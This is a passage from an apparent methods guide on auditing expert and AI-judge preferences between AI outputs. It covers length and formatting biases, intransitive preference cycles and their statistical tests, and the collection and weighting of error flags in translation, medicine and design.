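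Converting all outputs to one format removes differences in formatting. A program can remove bold and heading formatting without changing the words, but tables and code are harder to convert without making them less useful. Hwang and colleagues suspect that their uniform format put Elicit's reports at a disadvantage. Excluding Elicit raised the rank correlation across systems between the automatic score and the experts' preferences from 0.40 to 0.70.

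The format may not be the whole explanation, however. Experts also often disagreed with the automatic score on Elicit's reports when they checked whether the cited sources supported particular claims. Leaving those reports out raised agreement from 69% to 75% on whether claims had full support, and from 75% to 81% on whether each citation was relevant. Layout should matter much less for such a check, so the experts may have had other reasons to rank Elicit lower. Showing some experts the reports in their original layout would have helped settle this.

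Regression takes little extra work because it keeps the outputs as they are and uses every verdict. But if a measured feature goes along with real quality, regression removes that quality from the verdict too, as may have happened in the French data. It also misses features that nobody measured, and it needs pairs in which the better output is the shorter or plainer one. In *JudgmentBench*, the better output was shorter in only about 11 of the 1,530 original comparisons. When Yang and colleagues ran a regression on all the original comparisons, the size of the length gap had no significant effect (p = 0.206). An auditor who stopped there might have concluded that length was unimportant, but the inversion experiment suggested otherwise.

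Deliberate inversion creates the missing pairs, but it requires new outputs and new verdicts, and it can count useful content as an effect of length. A variant in *Judging the Judges* (2026) reduces that problem by altering the same answer in two ways, once by adding text that is mostly filler and once by cutting real content. Judges who simply like length and judges who care about content will both prefer the original to the cut version, but only those who like length will prefer the padded version to the original.

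The researchers ran this test on five AI judges. Three usually preferred the original answer to the cut one, but they also preferred the padded answer to the original, so they penalized missing content while rewarding filler. Claude chose the original over the cut answer 96% of the time and slightly preferred it to the padded one. The same test would work with experts, but a specialist should check the versions first, because text that looks like filler to its writer may contain a caveat that a physician or lawyer considers important.

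Formatting allows an even cleaner test, because the words can stay the same. In the invented example of the services agreement, output A cites the crucial clause in plain text, while output B has neat headings but omits the clause. The auditor could make a plain and a formatted version of each, then have half of the lawyers compare formatted A with plain B and the other half compare plain A with formatted B. If A wins 84% of the first comparisons and 62% of the second, A would win 73% with formatting balanced, and formatting shifts that rate by 11 points in either direction. Those 11 points can't come from better legal analysis, but they could reflect a fair preference for a memo that is easier to read. The auditor should count them as an error only if the instructions told the lawyers to ignore presentation.

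## Intransitive preferences and how to test for them

Length can matter to an expert in some pairs and not in others. Suppose a physician compares three treatment plans. Plan A has nine pages, B has six and C has three, and the longer plans are more thorough. The physician picks A over B and B over C for thoroughness, but picks C over A because nine pages look excessive next to three.

These three verdicts form a cycle, and preferences that contain one are intransitive. No single score can represent them, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

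### Where cycles come from

The physician's cycle arises because the physician judges different pairs by different qualities. The cycle would probably recur if the physician judged the same plans again next week.

Noise can produce a cycle even if the expert's preferences are consistent. A lawyer who sees only small differences between three memos may prefer A to B and B to C, then hurriedly pick C over A. If the lawyer compared A and C again, they would probably pick A.

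A panel can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one lawyer ranks three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three lawyers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. More verdicts from the same lawyers would only confirm the cycle, so the auditor has to examine each lawyer's verdicts separately to find that nobody's preferences are intransitive.

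One person's choices can also form a cycle when their priorities change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Each choice follows a consistent ranking by distance, but the ranking changes with the classroom. An expert who cares most about accuracy in the morning and about readability when tired could produce a similar pattern.

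### Counting one expert's cycles

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a test for cycles in one person's choices. The expert judges every possible pair of n outputs, and the auditor counts how many times each output wins. In any group of three outputs without a cycle, exactly one output beats both of the others. An output with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 groups. Subtracting these groups from the total leaves the cycles:

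cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all outputs

The coefficient of consistence then compares this count with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − cycles / maximum

The maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

For example, suppose five outputs have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Of the 10 groups of three, 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 have no cycle, which leaves two cycles. The maximum for five outputs is five cycles, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

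An expert who tossed a coin for every verdict would be almost as consistent on average. The three verdicts in a group can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so coin tosses produce cycles in a quarter of the groups. Five outputs form ten groups of three, which gives an average of 2.5 cycles. Coin tosses produce two cycles or fewer 47% of the time, and none 12% of the time. With only five outputs, one expert's coefficient is therefore very weak evidence.

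The number of cycles can also depend heavily on a single verdict. A statistics manual from the University of Tübingen reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, in which a dog chose between six foods. The dog's choices contain five of a possible eight cycles, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. Random choices would also give five cycles on average. Four of the dog's five cycles include its choice of apple over meat, and reversing that choice would raise the coefficient to 0.875.

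Regenwetter and colleagues make the same point with a ranking of 102 items. Reversing one pair creates a single cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are first and last. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, notes that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting groups of three only by simplicity and convenience. An alternative is to count the fewest verdicts that would have to change to remove every cycle. For the dog, that number is two. Brown and Peterson (2009), in *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison*, describe a procedure for isolating a person's inconsistent choices. In an audit, the expert can then judge those pairs again.

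### How many cycles noise produces

Experts are not coin tossers, so the auditor needs a more realistic baseline. Suppose an expert truly ranks three outputs A, B, C, and each verdict independently follows that ranking with probability p. There are two ways to get a cycle. Either only the verdict on A and C goes against the ranking, or only that verdict follows it. The chance of a cycle is therefore

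p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons. At that rate, noise alone would produce cycles in about 22% of triples (sets of three outputs in which one expert judges all three pairs). An auditor has to find cycles in clearly more than 22% of triples before calling anyone's preferences intransitive.

However, 66.9% is the rate at which lawyers followed the intended order of quality, not their own. A lawyer who always prefers the shorter answer would often go against the intended order without producing a single cycle. The right value of p is how often an expert's verdicts follow that expert's own usual preferences, which the auditor can estimate by repeating some pairs. If the expert gives the same verdict on a repeat with probability s, then

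p(1 − p) = (1 − s)/2

Noise should therefore produce cycles in half as large a share of triples as the share of verdicts that change on a repeat.

| Verdicts that follow the expert's own ranking | Same verdict on a repeat | Triples with a cycle from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 56% | 22% |
| 80% | 68% | 16% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 97% | 94% | 3% |

The baseline varies widely between studies. Users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their preferences after three days, which implies a baseline of 16%, while researchers in *SciArena* repeated 94% of theirs, which implies 3%.

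These baselines are somewhat too high if the best and worst outputs are much easier to tell apart than neighboring ones. If neighbors differ in strength by 0.7 under the Bradley-Terry model, verdicts match the ranking 67% of the time for neighboring outputs and 80% of the time for the best and worst, and 18% of triples contain a cycle. The model also implies that cycles in both directions are equally common. If "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" turns up much more often than its reverse, a single strength for each output can't explain the verdicts, even if the total number of cycles is ordinary. The cause could still be a ranking that sometimes changes, as with the professor.

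### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that people have intransitive preferences comes from experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. In the main one, people chose between five gambles in which a larger prize came with a lower chance of winning. Regenwetter and colleagues later used the same gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Neighboring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. When the same person compares the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances is hard to ignore, and they may take the safer one. The physician's verdicts on the treatment plans follow the same pattern.

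Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. Each chose one gamble from each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair, with other gambles in between to make earlier choices harder to remember. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most of the 20 trials. He found cycles among these preferences and concluded that an individual's preferences can be intransitive.

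Regenwetter and colleagues object that the professor's choices would fail this test too, although she is never inconsistent on any given day. They ask instead whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Suppose a person ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both must be true at least 80% of the time, and whenever both are true, A is also above C. If the person chooses A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain it, even though the majority choices contain no cycle. The general condition is

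P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

and the same must hold in the opposite direction. The professor's three rates add up to exactly 2, so she passes. The other person's rates add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is too high.

Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice rates outside these limits, but chance could easily explain all but one of these cases. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair within three sets of five gambles, seeing each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. In a simulation, the test detected about 77% of randomly selected violations, so low power alone is unlikely to explain why it found so few.

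The experiment also shows that a count of cycles can mislead. Each set of choices contained 200 groups of three, in which coin tosses would produce about 50 cycles. The two sets that broke the limits had 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve of the sets within the limits had more than 29, and one had 55. Many of those cycles probably came from students who had no strong preference but had to choose anyway. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say they are indifferent. An auditor who asks experts how large each difference is can similarly recount the cycles without the pairs whose difference an expert called negligible.

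The dispute isn't fully settled. Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the reanalysis assumes a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences at every choice. A person who keeps the same ranking for a whole session would violate this assumption. Regenwetter and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals had predictable cycles in their majority choices. But *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several replications that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Choices between ordinary goods and sums of money also seem largely transitive, according to Peterson and Brown (1998) in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*.

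Lasting cycles within one person are probably uncommon, even with gambles designed to produce them. This is only indirect evidence about experts, because legal memos can differ in many more ways than gambles. But the condition on the three rates is directly useful for a panel. If 60% of experts prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the experts may simply have different rankings. If the rates are 75%, 70% and 70%, they add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, and with enough verdicts the auditor can conclude that at least some of the experts are intransitive.

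### What a cycle means for the reward model

A reward model that gives each output a single score can match at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. If a share c of triples contain cycles, its agreement with the verdicts can't exceed 1 − c/3. With cycles in 22% of triples, the limit is about 93%.

This limit matters little when noise causes the cycles, because the noise already sets a lower one, such as about 80% for the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

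Averaging more verdicts doesn't remove lasting cycles. The three lawyers described earlier rank the outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A reward model that scores A highest and C lowest matches the majority on every pair except A and C. It matches five of the nine individual verdicts, or 56%, and no other set of scores does better. Scoring C above A would fix that mismatch but create another. The auditor should therefore not count such a mismatch as a fault that better training could correct.

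Training on cycles can also make a reward model miss real preferences. If experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same rate, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance for each pair, just as it would if the experts had no preference.

### Models that allow cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with several numbers. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, each output has two coordinates, x and y. The advantage of A over B is then

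x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

This advantage replaces the difference in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. If y is 1 for every output, the advantage is x(A) − x(B), and the two models are the same. But if A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each has an advantage of 0.87 over the next, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The full model uses more coordinates and adjusts their weights to the task.

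Models that read two outputs together can also represent cycles, but they have to run on every pair, which means 45 runs for ten outputs. The General Preference Model processes each output only once.

To test the new model, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one cycle, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. The new model predicted 100% of the preferences in four such datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. That is close to the best a Bradley-Terry model can do, since it gives each answer a single score and so can't match more than two-thirds of the preferences in these cycles. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles. It doesn't show that people's overall judgments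 contain any, because the researchers created these cycles by switching the criterion between pairs.

On RewardBench, which wasn't designed to test for cycles, the new model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The extra coordinates may have helped for reasons unrelated to cycles.

The additional flexibility has drawbacks. The model gives no overall score to rank outputs by. Zhang and colleagues instead average each output's advantage over a set of others, so its rank depends on which outputs are in the set. Language models trained with the new model also wrote longer answers. In one comparison, after three rounds of training, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 48.3% with the new model and 44.2% with a Bradley-Terry reward model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But the answers were 20% longer, and after a correction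 for length the new model had the lower win rate, 37.7% against 42.2%. The correction also reversed the result in most of the other comparisons. A more flexible model may therefore fit the judges' preference for length better, along with their other preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, keep ordinary rankings but allow several of them. Each choice follows one ranking, drawn at random according to its weight, and there is also some chance of a purely random pick:

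P(A beats B) = the sum over all rankings k of weight(k) × [r(k)/2 + (1 − r(k)) / (1 + e^(−(a(k) − b(k))))]

Here r(k) is the chance of a random pick under ranking k, and a(k) and b(k) are the strengths of A and B in that ranking. Such a mixture can reproduce the professor's choices but not the circle with 70% win rates, because those rates add up to more than 2.

The study concerned the preferences of language models, not people's preferences between AI outputs. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues first tested whether any single ranking with random noise could explain the choices, and rejected that explanation in nearly all cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive,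 the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The cycles remained when the researchers held the question's wording and the order of the items constant.

The mixture predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had effectively only one ranking, so multiple rankings can't explain any cycles in those cases. The researchers also fitted the mixture to existing human choices in the self-driving car dilemmas, which gave the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings.

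This approach needs far more data than most expert audits can collect. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and Chawla and colleagues presented each pair in at least eight ways, so each model and task needed at least 9,800 comparisons. At the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, that would take more than 300 hours. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Four of the fits to real data did not converge properly. If the auditor already knows which groups are likely to disagree, such as surgeons and family physicians, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group is much simpler.

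### Looking for cycles in experts' verdicts

*JudgmentBench* allows a first count of cycles in experts' judgments of AI outputs. Each lawyer judged all three pairs of the same three answers, so the 1,530 verdicts form 510 triples. A triple is a cycle exactly when each answer wins once. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of cycles, but it is easy to count them from the released data.

The result would be harder to interpret because the lawyers never judged an unchanged pair twice. The follow-up on length replaced one answer in every pair, so there is no direct estimate of their consistency. The safest baseline is therefore 25%, the highest rate of intransitive triples that independent noise around a single Bradley-Terry ranking can produce. 510 independent triples would usually be enough to distinguish a true rate of 31% from 25%, but each lawyer supplied about ten, which weakens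 the test.

A low count of cycles wouldn't prove much either, because the lawyers judged the three pairs of a task together. A lawyer who had just picked A over B and B over C might have picked A over C without rereading either, hiding a cycle that would have appeared if they had judged each pair independently.

A new audit can avoid both problems by spreading the three pairs of a triple among other tasks and repeating some pairs later. If experts give the same verdict on 82% of the repeated pairs, noise should produce about 9 cycles in 100 triples, and 20 would be difficult to explain by noise alone. The auditor can also show the same expert all three pairs of a cycle again. If each verdict follows a consistent ranking 90% of the time, the same cycle will reappear by chance in fewer than one in ten attempts. A cycle that keeps recurring is therefore good evidence that the expert's preferences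 are intransitive.

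## Why a verdict does not locate the error, and what error flags add

Even an expert with perfectly consistent preferences can choose an answer that contains a dangerous mistake. Suppose a patient asks how to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and a physician compares two AI-written answers and picks answer A. Answer A has clear headings, explains why the patient needs regular blood tests and folic acid, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor, but it says to take 15 mg a day. Patients with this disease take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Answer B gives the correct weekly dose, but in one dense paragraph that leaves out folic acid.

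The physician may have skimmed past the dose. They may have noticed it, assumed a pharmacist would catch it, and preferred A for everything else. Or, if they rarely prescribe the drug, they may have thought the schedule in B was wrong. In each case, the auditor sees the same record, a win for A.

More verdicts on the same pair don't settle the question. Suppose A wins 70% of the time among physicians who miss the error. If a share d of physicians notice it, and A still wins with probability v among those, then

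A's win rate = (1 − d) × 70% + d × v

Suppose physicians compare two answers, A and B, and A contains a dosing error. If 30% of the physicians notice the error and reject A, and 70% of the rest prefer A, then A wins 49% of comparisons. A also wins 49% if everyone notices the error and 49% prefer A anyway. The first panel needs more time or a reason to check doses, while the second needs clearer instructions about safety. A win for B would be ambiguous too, because the physician might have picked it for being short.

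Other overall judgments can miss a single error in the same way. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had an AI model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into medical answers and leave the rest unchanged. AI graders then scored both versions with the rubrics of three public medical tests. On all three, the most common result was the same score for both versions. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, with two clinicians per pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Dose errors were among the types the rubrics were worst at detecting. The study didn't ask physicians to choose between the versions, so it doesn't show how often they would have missed the errors.

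A general question about accuracy may not be enough to catch errors either. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 93.4% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, passed a general check for incorrect medical information. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions made at least one of them.

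### Overall preference and separate qualities

An overall preference can also hide which quality the experts cared about. Hwang and colleagues tested this with their set of research reports from six AI systems. Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, read three reports on each question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair.

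The automatic score was the average of four measures, all from a language model:

- Coverage is the share of the necessary points that the report includes.
- Relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation recall is the share of its claims that the cited sources fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they are attached to.

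The rank correlation between the automatic score and the experts' preferences was 0.40 across systems and only 0.25 across individual reports. The first figure is a rough estimate because, with only six systems, reversing the order of one pair changes it by about 0.13. Where the experts agreed with each other, the correlation was 0.60 across systems but still only 0.36 across reports. The score therefore helps predict which system experts tend to prefer, but is of little use for predicting which of two particular reports they will choose.

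In a second experiment, the experts also judged the four qualities separately. They rated coverage on a five-point scale, ticked a box beside each irrelevant passage and checked five to eight central claims against their citations. Four "near experts" did this for 20 existing questions close to their fields (60 pairs). All five then did it as "deep experts" for 25 questions they had written on topics they knew intimately (75 pairs). The table shows how often each automatic measure agreed with the experts' overall preference, and how often it agreed with their judgment of the same quality.

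| Automatic measure | Near experts, overall preference | Near experts, same quality | Deep experts, overall preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

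When near experts rated coverage itself rather than giving an overall preference, their agreement with the coverage measure rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, and the rank correlation rose from 0.00 to 0.49. The measure had apparently captured coverage fairly well, and the experts had based their overall choices on other things. An auditor who had only the overall preferences might have concluded that the measure was useless. The evidence is weaker for deep experts. Their agreement on coverage rose about as much, but the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.21, so part of the rise in agreement may come from how the study handled ties.

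The experts also weighed the qualities differently. One expert's overall choices most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall and relevance. Two such experts may prefer different reports even if they agree completely about what is wrong with each.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the language model judges more like a near expert than a deep one, because its average score matched near experts' overall preferences in 65.0% of 60 pairs and deep experts' in 57.3% of 75 pairs. With so few pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance. The two sets also used different questions, and one of the six systems was no longer available for the second set.

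A follow-up gives somewhat better evidence that depth of knowledge matters. The experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the language model had judged differently, and they saw the model's reasoning where it was available. Near experts and deep experts both firmly kept their own judgment in about 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, near experts switched to the model's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. If an audit shows experts the AI's reasoning before they judge, the less specialized ones may agree with it partly because it persuaded them.

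### How to collect error flags

An auditor couldn't tell from a low accuracy rating that the problem in answer A is the word "day". An error flag would show this, because the expert attaches it to a particular passage and records the kind of error and usually its severity. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts in seven fields flagged and explained errors in pairs of answers to 698 questions.

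The auditor has to decide whether experts flag errors before or after giving a verdict. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked their reasons before choosing an answer. Flagging first probably produces more careful verdicts, but the auditor can't find out what the experts would otherwise have overlooked. An audit can get both the careful verdicts and this information with the following procedure.

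1. The expert gives a verdict.
2. The expert marks each error in both outputs, selecting the shortest passage that contains it. For answer A, that is "15 mg a day".
3. For each error, the expert picks a kind from a short list, such as wrong dose, false claim or unsupported conclusion, with "other" as an option.
4. The expert rates the severity by its consequences. The instructions in *MedVAL* (2025), a study of AI-written medical text, told physicians to flag an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety.
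5. The expert says whether they had noticed the error before the verdict, and whether they would have chosen differently without it.
6. The expert may change the verdict, and the auditor keeps both versions.

If the physician switches from A to B after flagging the dose, they probably missed the problem when they gave the first verdict. A physician who flags the dose as dangerous and still prefers A shows the auditor that the verdict did not depend on safety.

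Omissions need a separate field because the output has no passage to mark. In translation, annotators can mark the part of the source text that was left out, as they did in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026). A physician judging an answer usually has no source text and has to write down what is missing. The last question to annotators in that study was whether they had captured all the important errors, which would also be useful to ask in an audit.

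Experts may be wrong about what decided their verdict, like the shoppers in one study who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings. The auditor can check whether a flagged error mattered by correcting the passage and showing the revised pair to other experts. If A wins 49% of comparisons with the incorrect daily dose and 70% with the correct weekly one, the error lowers its win rate by 21 percentage points.

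### Severity weights from translation

Translation researchers have the most experience with error flags. Their main scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of European research projects in the 2010s. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it for a large study in which professional translators highlighted each error in a passage and gave it a category and a severity. The study weighted errors by category and severity.

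| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A passage's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the translators, so lower is better. Translators marked at most five errors per passage, which kept long passages from getting very high scores.

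Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used weights of 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical errors, and also found these the most stable of the sets it tested. Stability is a statistical reason for choosing weights, and it doesn't mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

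In medicine, adding up error weights can give absurd results. If answer A's daily dose of methotrexate counts as one major error, A gets 5 points, while an answer B with six clumsy phrases gets 6 and scores as worse. With a weight of 10 for major errors, 11 clumsy phrases would have the same effect. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level because its meaning depends on context and translators would have applied it subjectively. An audit in a single field can define it more precisely, for example as an error that could cause serious injury if the patient followed the advice.

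It is less clear how much flagging improved the translators' judgment. A freely paraphrased human translation ranked last of ten in the competition's official ratings but third by error flags. Other professional translators, who rated each passage from 0 to 6 without flagging errors, also ranked it third, so flagging wasn't needed to recognize its quality. The flags and the 0-to-6 ratings ranked the systems nearly the same, but their rank correlation on single passages was only about 0.5. The study can't show which was more accurate on those passages, because it used the flags as its standard.

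### Marking errors side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested error flags and comparisons, separately and combined. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only chose the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

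| | Flags, one at a time | Flags, side by side | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Side-by-side flags produced the highest agreement, although it was still low. A likely reason is that they reduce spurious differences. If a translator flags an error in one translation but overlooks the same error in another, the first gets a worse score even though both contain the error. When translators worked on one translation at a time, they marked 27% of shared errors consistently in Chinese to English and 45% in English to German. With two translations side by side, they marked 68% and 79% consistently.

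Consistency also rose between translations that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the translators' standards. But they collected the single-translation flags in 2023 and the others in 2024, so another year of practice may explain part of the improvement.

Seeing two translations side by side also seems to help experts notice errors. In a sample of 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system, translators who saw two translations together marked many accuracy errors that nobody had marked when the translation appeared alone. This is some of the more direct evidence for the effect, but the passages were short, averaging 32 English words in one language pair and 72 in the other. Two short translations are much easier to line up than two legal memos, which may not make their points in the same order.

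### What designers' marks and revisions add

Experts can also mark what they would change, or make the change themselves. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, asked 21 professional designers at a large technology company to give feedback on AI-generated app and web screens. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four methods: ranking two screens, writing comments on a screen, drawing boxes or points on it with remarks attached, and revising it in design software.

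Six members of the research team, all specialists in human-computer interaction, later saw pairs of screens from each method and chose the better one without knowing the designer's preference.

| Method | Items collected | Agreement with the outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketched marks | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% |

Designers ranked 4.8 pairs a minute but needed 3.45 minutes for a revision, so one revision took about as long as 17 rankings.

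The methods produced different pairs, so the results do not show that designers judge better when they revise. A ranking pair had two different AI-generated screens, and the researchers had already filtered out many obviously bad ones. The other pairs had an original screen and an improved version of it. Designers made the improvements themselves for revisions, while a language model edited the screen according to their remarks for comments and sketched marks. It should be easier to see that a professional's fix has improved a screen than to choose between two decent screens with different faults. The 49.2% therefore reflects harder pairs as well as any noise in the designers' rankings.

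The language model's editing also affected the middle two figures. The model can easily carry out a remark such as "make this text larger", but it has to guess what the designer wanted when the complaint is about poor information hierarchy. If the 695 outside judgments were split about evenly among the methods, the gap between comments and sketched marks could also be chance. A fair test would show other designers the original and revised screens in the ranking interface and compare agreement on the same pairs.

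The sketched marks seem to contain more usable information per item than the rankings. Wu and colleagues trained screen-generating models on each kind of feedback, and the same six judges liked the output from training on sketched marks best, although there were only about a sixth as many marks as rankings. An audit could use revisions too. If a physician changes "day" to "week" in answer A, the auditor has two versions that differ only in the dose, and the reward model should score the corrected one higher.

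### The costs of flags

Flagging errors takes time. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also judged each quality separately. For translation, Song and colleagues estimate that verdicts alone cost about a third less than flags. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore want verdicts alone on most pairs and flags on a random subset.

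Experts also miss errors while flagging, so an output without flags may still contain some. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators rechecked a set of flags without knowing who had made them. They added new flags equal to 30% to 41% of the original number when the flags were their own, and 55% to 59% when they were a colleague's.

When two experts independently flag errors in the same outputs, the auditor can roughly estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and they have 6 in common, the second expert found half of the first one's errors. If the second expert also found half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for the other too.

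Rechecking is risky because experts may trust the existing flags. Riley and colleagues planted false flags on words that no translator had marked. The rechecking translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator left 79%. Flags from an AI system could have the same effect. Farrow and colleagues tested a program that checks each claim in an answer against web searches. It caught about 78% of the inserted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. A physician could use such a list after making their own flags, but shouldn't accept it unchecked.

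Experts may disagree on whether something is an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians agreed on whether an error was present with a kappa of only 0.260. Severity ratings also depend partly on each expert's standards. Among Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese-to-English translators, the strictest gave error scores 26% above the average and the most lenient 29% below it.

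Reviewers disagree less about some kinds of error. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers agreed on whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment in 69.2% of pairs, and in 84% after the researchers excluded four kinds of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. The reviewers agreed strongly on wrong doses. Severity ratings are therefore more dependable for errors with a definite consequence than for faults of tone or confidence.

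Perhaps the most serious drawback of flags is that they draw attention to what is easy to mark. Punctuation accounted for 20.3% of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' translators marked in English-to-German translations, but only 0.2% of those punctuation errors were major. The designers' sketched marks mostly concerned particular regions of the screen, while their written comments were more often about the whole. An expert busy marking phrases may overlook a weak argument that runs through an entire memo.

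In *Does the Citation Matter?*, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Google's overviews lost, and stated errors for only 11%. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions may be harder to find because the reader has to recognize what is absent. A count of flags would therefore favor a short, correct answer that says little. The overall verdict partly corrects for this, so it is worth keeping alongside the flags.

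### When a flag should override a verdict

Most flags should not change the recorded verdict. An expert who flags two small errors in A and none in B may still reasonably prefer A. If every flag could reverse a verdict, the audit would lose the expert's judgment of how to weigh one fault against another.

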